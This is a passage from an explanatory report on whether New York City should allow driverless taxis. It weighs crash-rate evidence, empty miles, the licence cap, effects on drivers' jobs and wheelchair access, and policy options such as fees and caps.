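Injuries are common enough to measure sooner, but eight cars are too few. In the first Hunter College report, the for-hire fleet had 2.15 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, eight cars would have about 0.6 injury crashes a year and a slightly better than even chance of having none.

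Five million miles would be a reasonable target for a test in New York. Over that distance, a fleet no better than the city's professional drivers would have about 11 injury crashes, with only about a 4% chance of having five or fewer. A fleet with Waymo's national rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles would have three or four, with about an 85% chance of having five or fewer. About 140 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could cover five million miles in a year.

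A small pilot is more useful for testing how the cars handle everyday situations. If each car passes a double-parked vehicle once a mile, eight cars would do so 292,000 times in a year. If they passed safely every time, the city could be 95% confident that they fail less than once in about 97,000 tries. A fault that appears every 10,000 miles would turn up about 29 times in that year, so the pilot could find it before it affected a large fleet.

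Such a pilot can therefore show that a system has serious trouble on New York's streets, but not that it is safer than a taxi driver. With a safety driver aboard, the crash count would also depend partly on that person's driving.

### New York's streets and weather

When the Hunter College report came out, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher warned Gothamist against extrapolating from one place to another and said the company could not be certain how much safer its cars would make New York.

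The best evidence that Waymo's safety record would hold in New York is that its crash rate varies little between cities. Waymo has between 0.52 (Austin) and 0.86 (Los Angeles) injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers have between 1.95 (Phoenix) and 6.71 (San Francisco). If Waymo's rate in New York were in the same range, the size of the improvement would depend mostly on how often human drivers crash there. But five cities are a small sample, and all five have mild winters.

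**Lower speeds** probably reduce robotaxis' safety advantage. New York's usual limit of 25 mph already makes crashes less severe, so a robotaxi would have fewer serious injuries to prevent. Waymo has experience on slow streets, since nearly half its crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less. But nobody has published the miles by speed limit needed to compare its crash rate there with human drivers'.

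**Heavy traffic** could also reduce Waymo's safety advantage. Stop-and-go driving creates many chances for rear-end crashes, and Waymo's 48% reduction in these crashes is the smallest in the table. But its reductions are above 90% for crashes at intersections and with pedestrians, which matter a great deal in New York.

Driverless taxis would encounter many more pedestrians in New York. Waymo has had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 expected for human drivers, which is strong evidence that it injures fewer pedestrians than they do in the places where it drives. Midtown has more people per block than almost any of those places, so Waymo would probably hit more pedestrians per mile there than it does elsewhere, even if it kept the same advantage over human drivers.

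**Cyclists** are a bigger uncertainty because the two studies' results conflict and neither covers New York's fast delivery e-bikes. A supervised test could show how early the car detects an e-bike coming the wrong way, but it would probably record too few collisions to compare with human drivers.

**Double parking** is not a separate category in any of the crash studies, but Jang's findings on sideswipes are relevant. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. This suggests that driverless cars tend to wait while other drivers squeeze past. This is a safe habit, but on a one-lane cross street it could block the traffic behind them.

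**Snow** is the clearest gap in the evidence. Waymo says its five cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its figures nor the human ones include driving in snow. Denver, where Waymo has a small fleet, should provide the first evidence. Until then, New York could issue permits that bar driverless taxis from operating in snow. That would limit the risk, but it would also suspend service on days when people may need it most.

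### The right human to compare with

Professional drivers are the better benchmark for New York, because a robotaxi service there would mostly replace taxi and app rides. Most studies instead compare robotaxis with the average driver, which would be the right comparison if robotaxis replaced a random sample of traffic.

Waymo says no public data exist to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. New York is closer to having such data than most cities because the TLC requires crash reports from the vehicles it licenses. If the TLC and the police used the same definition of a serious injury, researchers could repeat the Hunter College comparison without its error.

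An alert, sober driver would be a stricter benchmark, and is closer to Britain's "competent and careful" standard. Waymo already uses a model of such a driver in its collision avoidance tests. But it can't calculate a crash rate for alert, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

### Companies other than Waymo

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study counted 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox from 2021 to 2024, but that count means little without the number of miles Zoox drove. Tesla began its driverless service in Texas after the study period ended.

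Cruise's record shows that Waymo's safety results can't be generalized to other driverless taxi companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless service in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, using about one million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million Cruise miles. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise had significantly more. Both companies held driverless permits from the same state agencies at the time.

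Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared types of crashes instead of crash rates. The study covers every company that files federal reports on automated driving, and uses a language model to sort their written accounts of crashes. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit another vehicle about as often as they were hit, while driverless cars were hit about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle.

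That ratio changed little when Jang left out the largest operator, but the range widened to between zero and almost one in two. A company could also have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often, so the method can't replace mileage data. New York City's testing rule requires companies to report their miles, so the city could calculate a crash rate for any company with a permit, though a small test would give only a very rough rate.

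## What would robotaxis do to traffic, jobs and access?

Robotaxis that crash less often per mile can still make a city's streets worse if they add enough miles of driving. In New York, the effect depends heavily on whether they would replace existing taxi and app-car rides or add new ones.

### Empty miles

California offers the best measurements because Waymo has to report its miles there in three parts: waiting for a request, driving to a pickup, and carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* covers 86 million miles from August 2023 to December 2025, and passengers were aboard for only about 54% of them. That share began at 36%, rose as the service grew, and has stayed at 55–57% since mid-2025. By the end of 2025, cars waited about 18 minutes between rides, compared with an average of nearly 29 over the whole period, but the shorter waits did not raise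 the share further. Zoox, which has a smaller fleet, did worse, driving 56.7% of its California miles empty in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*.

Human drivers also cruise without passengers. The July report from Hunter College and Open Plans estimated that a Waymo in California drives 1.71 total miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for an Uber or Lyft in New York. Abdelhalim's late-2025 figures imply a slightly higher ratio for Waymo, about 1.8.

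Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported the Hunter team's estimate for 2,000 robotaxis, assuming all their rides were new. The other two rows below follow from the team's ratios.

| What 2,000 robotaxis do | Extra miles driven in New York each day |
|---|---|
| Give only new rides | 293,800 |
| Replace Uber and Lyft rides | About 38,000 |
| Replace those rides, but find parking for only a quarter of their waiting time | About 100,000 |

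Robotaxis in California spend about 58% of their waiting time parked, which would be hard to do in Manhattan. In the Hunter team's model, each percentage-point drop in parking adds 1.5% to a robotaxi's empty miles. Another modeling study, cited by Streetsblog, found that keeping driverless cars from waiting at the curb raised their daily miles by nearly 60%.

Waymo agrees that parking is a problem in New York and has offered to help the city manage its curbs. It also told Streetsblog NYC that its empty miles in California were falling. Abdelhalim's data show that empty miles per trip fell through the end of 2025, but that their share of Waymo's driving stopped falling in mid-2025, at 43–45%. Waymo's best argument is that it had only about 3,500 cars nationwide in July, so it could not replace New York's for-hire fleet soon.

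There is less evidence on new rides. On one ride-hailing platform that assigned robotaxis to customers almost at random, people who got one took 23% more rides a week afterwards, and their ordinary rides did not fall. Price could matter even more. Gridwise Analytics (2026), which sells data on app drivers' work, cites S&P Global projections that robotaxi companies will need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for human drivers now. A fare that low would attract people who now take the subway or a bus. Researchers attributed a drop of about 10% in San Francisco's bus ridership between 2010 and 2015 to Uber and Lyft, but found no significant effect on light rail.

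San Francisco's recent traffic counts don't show how robotaxis affect traffic. Midweek traffic rose 5% between 2023 and 2025 but remained 8% below its 2019 level, according to SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program 2025*. A return to offices could explain the rise. Streetsblog NYC pointed out in April that Waymo had not shown that its service gets people out of their own cars.

### Would New York's cap or congestion charge hold them back?

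Since 2018 the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) has had the power to limit the number of for-hire vehicles, which include Uber and Lyft cars but not yellow taxis. It now issues almost no new licenses except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The TLC's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) counted 103,618 licensed cars, 14% fewer than in August 2019, and the TLC kept the limit in place.

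If the TLC allowed driverless cars into for-hire service, this cap would stop Waymo from getting new licenses for its current cars. They are electric, and the TLC says no wheelchair-accessible electric vehicle is on sale in the United States. A robotaxi company might get around the cap by working with a fleet owner that already holds licenses and wants to replace its cars.

The cap would then do little to limit traffic, because it limits the number of cars and not the miles they drive. Uber and Lyft cars in New York averaged about nine rides a day each in December 2025, since many drivers work part-time and none can work around the clock. Waymo's cars in California each give about 24 rides a day. A company that replaced 1,000 human-driven cars with 1,000 robotaxis would stay within the cap and could provide nearly three times as many rides.

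The congestion charge would apply to robotaxis, but not to the miles they drive without passengers. Since January 2025, vehicles have paid to enter Manhattan below 60th Street. Taxi and app passengers instead pay per trip, at $0.75 for a taxi and $1.50 for an Uber or Lyft. If robotaxis paid the same way, a car that circled Midtown for half an hour between fares would owe nothing for that time.

The charge has also done more to reduce private traffic than for-hire traffic. In the first ten months of 2025, vehicle entries into the zone fell 11%. Uber and Lyft trips there fell 4.5% through September, but taxi trips rose 17%, so the combined total rose 1.4%. Part of the taxi increase came from Uber passing ride requests to taxis.

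### Blocked fire crews

In 2023, when Waymo and Cruise each had only a few hundred cars in San Francisco, the city's fire department logged more than 50 incidents with driverless cars. In January a Cruise car drove toward hoses at a fire, and firefighters broke its window to stop it. In August another Cruise car collided with a fire truck on its way to a call, and the state DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. The fire department also reported that two Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a man who later died. Cruise said its video showed that the ambulance had room to pass.

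Fifty incidents is a small number for a department that answers well over 100,000 calls a year, but one blocked engine can matter a great deal to the person waiting for it. Many of the best-known cases involved Cruise, which no longer operates. California has since tightened its rules on emergency access and reporting stranded cars.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for later years, so it is hard to tell how much these changes have helped. Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals and its stalled cars during the 2025 power cut suggest that the problem persists. Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) argues, using traffic-center data obtained by Fast Company, that Waymo is taking up more of San Francisco employees' time.

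A robotaxi waiting behind a double-parked van on a one-lane New York cross street could delay a fire engine. A human driver might mount the curb or back up when a firefighter shouts.

### Drivers' livelihoods

At the end of 2025 New York had 179,670 licensed taxi and for-hire drivers, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Not all of them drive full-time. The median Uber or Lyft driver earned between about $1,100 and $1,400 a week over the past year, before paying for the car, fuel and insurance.

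If 2,000 robotaxis each gave as many rides a day as Waymo's do in California, they would give about 48,000 in total, or 7% of Uber and Lyft's current daily rides in New York City. If those rides replaced existing ones, the robotaxis would do the work of about 5,500 cars with human drivers. Before any driver lost a license, all drivers could face longer waits between rides, or there could be fewer openings for new drivers.

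Many drivers remember how the price of taxi medallions fell after Uber arrived. A medallion is the transferable permit a yellow taxi needs, and the city issues a limited number. Prices passed $1 million in 2014, and drivers borrowed heavily to buy medallions. By 2018 some were selling for under $200,000. Owners owed far more than their medallions were worth, many went bankrupt, and several drivers took their own lives that year. In 2021, after a hunger strike, the city backed a deal that cut many of the loans to $170,000.

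Uber was only part of the cause. Lenders had offered loans that drivers could not repay from fares, and the city had promoted medallions as an investment while raising money by auctioning them. App drivers have no medallion to lose, but many owe money on cars they bought for the job.

Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told Newsday that robotaxis would cost hundreds of thousands of working-class families their main income. That is more families than the city has licensed drivers, so she was presumably including other places or other driving jobs. Nessen reported her stronger argument, that Uber made working conditions worse while robotaxis are "an actual existential threat to the idea of this job at all."

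Evidence from cities with robotaxis shows a smaller effect so far. Gridwise Analytics found that app drivers' trips per hour fell 5.3% in a year in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, compared with 2.6% nationally. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* reports that hourly pay fell 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix, while it rose 1.8% nationally.

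These comparisons are between cities, so robotaxis may not have caused all of the difference. Los Angeles, for example, had wildfires and civil unrest in 2025. In Austin and Phoenix, drivers spent slightly more of their time with passengers than before.

Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reported that a drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay and longer waits, but its only evidence is members' anecdotes and screenshots. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said human drivers in Atlanta and Austin were "making more money", and that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in those cities, partly to protect their earnings. The union and Uber could both be right about some drivers. Recruiting fewer drivers protects people who already drive but leaves out others who would have started. Research on mixed fleets described by UCLA Anderson Review suggests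 that drivers can gain or lose depending on how the company assigns rides.

Uber concedes in a policy paper that robotaxis will displace some drivers, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). New jobs in cleaning, charging and remote assistance will replace some of the lost work. George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* reports that labor would remain a significant cost for robotaxi companies. But Waymo has few remote assistants for the size of its fleet, and about half of them work abroad.

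### Who would get a ride

Blind passengers are among those with the most to gain from robotaxis, which have no driver to refuse a guide dog. Such refusals are illegal but still happen, and in September 2025 the Justice Department sued Uber over them. Uber disputes the claims. The National Federation of the Blind has supported driverless technology for years. The car still has to stop where the rider can find it, and Waymo's app lets riders sound the horn to help find it.

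It is hard to say how many ride refusals robotaxis would prevent in New York. New York City Council (2026) reports that passengers made 26,514 complaints about licensed drivers in fiscal 2025, but doesn't give a figure for complaints about refused rides.

Robotaxis could make it harder for wheelchair users to get a ride. After a lawsuit by disability groups and years of delay, more than 6,000 of New York's yellow taxis are now accessible, over half of those on the road. Including for-hire cars, the city has more than 13,500 accessible vehicles. The driver lowers the ramp and straps the chair down, so a driverless car would need equipment that the rider can operate alone. Waymo's current cars can't carry someone who stays in a wheelchair, and in some cities the company sends a van with a human driver instead.

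The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, a national legal group, has argued that driverless vehicles should be fully accessible from the start. New York has a practical reason to agree, since owners of accessible cabs would find it harder to keep them running if inaccessible robotaxis took enough business from taxis.

The outer boroughs need robotaxis less than supporters sometimes suggest. In January 2026, the average wait for an Uber or Lyft was between 4.4 and 6.6 minutes in every borough. Over the year, trips fell 6.1% in Manhattan and rose 7.5% to 9.4% in the other boroughs. Uber's policy paper says robotaxis usually stay in dense areas to maximize profits, and Waymo's New York tests covered only Manhattan and part of Brooklyn.

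Robotaxis in Manhattan might still help Queens indirectly. In one recent month, Uber passed more than 800,000 Manhattan ride requests to yellow taxis, and the TLC thinks this left more app drivers free to work in the other boroughs. Robotaxis could have the same effect, but those drivers would then compete for fares that are often less profitable.

### The cost of delay

If robotaxis are safer than the drivers they replace, each year without them means more injuries. The first Hunter College report, using city records, put New York's taxis and app cars at 2.15 injury crashes per million miles over 1.75 billion miles. That distance is roughly a year's driving, since it equals about six miles for each of the fleet's annual rides, so the fleet would have about 3,760 injury crashes a year.

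The table assumes that every robotaxi ride replaces a taxi or app ride and that robotaxis drive 14.8% more miles to carry the same passengers. The middle column uses the revised Hunter comparison, in which Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes per mile. The left column assumes half that reduction, and the right column uses Waymo's own comparison with average drivers.

| Share of taxi and app driving replaced | Avoided if robotaxis have 31% fewer injury crashes per mile | 62% fewer | 82% fewer |
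|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 1,900 robotaxis) | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| 25% (about 9,400) | 200 | 530 | 750 |
| 50% (about 18,700) | 390 | 1,060 | 1,490 |

These are injury crashes avoided each year, so the number of people spared injury would be somewhat higher. If robotaxis had 68% fewer injury crashes, the reduction IIHS found for all crashes that people would report to the police, the middle column would rise by about an eighth.

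The estimate depends more on the assumed share of robotaxi rides that replace taxi or app rides than on the crash rate. If 2,000 robotaxis served only people who would otherwise have walked or taken the subway, they would add about 90 injury crashes a year. In the middle case, robotaxis would reduce injuries only if at least 44% of their rides replaced a taxi or app ride.

Roughly 50,000 people are injured in New York traffic in a typical year, so a fleet of 2,000 robotaxis would make little difference to the total. It would probably prevent less than one death a year, because the whole for-hire fleet had only 15 fatal crashes over 1.75 billion miles. The journalist David Zipper argues in Streetsblog NYC's *A Solution, But To What Problem?* (2026) that a company interested mainly in safety would start in rural areas. Even without robotaxis, traffic deaths in New York City fell to 205 in 2025,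 the lowest number since 1910.

Zipper's argument is a good reason not to rely on robotaxis as a safety program, but it doesn't justify giving up a reduction of 110 injury crashes. A year's delay also does more harm than the first row suggests. It pushes back the service's whole growth, so the city eventually loses a year's benefit at full size. That could mean several hundred more crashes if robotaxis came to do a quarter of the driving, though Waymo would need more than twice its current national fleet to do that in New York alone.

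### Caps, fees and driver funds

A fleet cap is the simplest way to limit traffic and slow job losses, and New York already has the staff and rules to run one. But scarce licenses become valuable, as taxi medallions did. The city could avoid another bubble by issuing robotaxi licenses for a few years at a time and banning their resale. Capping miles would also work better than capping cars, because each robotaxi can run around the clock.

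A fee on empty miles would directly discourage cruising. At 50 cents per empty mile, a robotaxi that drove as Waymo's do in California would owe about $30 a day, or $1.27 a ride. The company would have a reason to park its cars, but they might then fill residential streets or stop in bus lanes, so the city would have to provide waiting spaces. The city would also need to verify the mileage. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), guidance from an association of city transportation officials, says that cities rarely have the data to measure robotaxis' effect on congestion.

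The fairest fee would apply to every for-hire car, since Uber and Lyft cars in New York drive about a third of their miles empty. But it would take money from the drivers the city wants to protect unless the apps had to pay it. Most new fees would need the state legislature's approval.

The Atlanta drivers' union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for job training and grants. At $1 a ride, 2,000 robotaxis in New York would raise about $17.5 million a year. Divided among the drivers of the 5,500 cars they might replace, that is about $3,200 each, or less than three weeks' gross earnings. Waymo has offered a one-time $20 million for a fund for displaced drivers, about as much as the fee would raise in a year. A fund could pay for a training course but could not make up for a lost job. Officials would also have to decide which drivers lost work because of robotaxis and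 which simply stopped driving.

Open Plans also suggests limiting robotaxis in dense commercial areas with good transit. This would keep them away from the worst traffic and many of the trips people could make by subway. It would also exclude them from the streets where companies most want to operate, so the companies might not come at all, and the boroughs outside Manhattan would not get the service.
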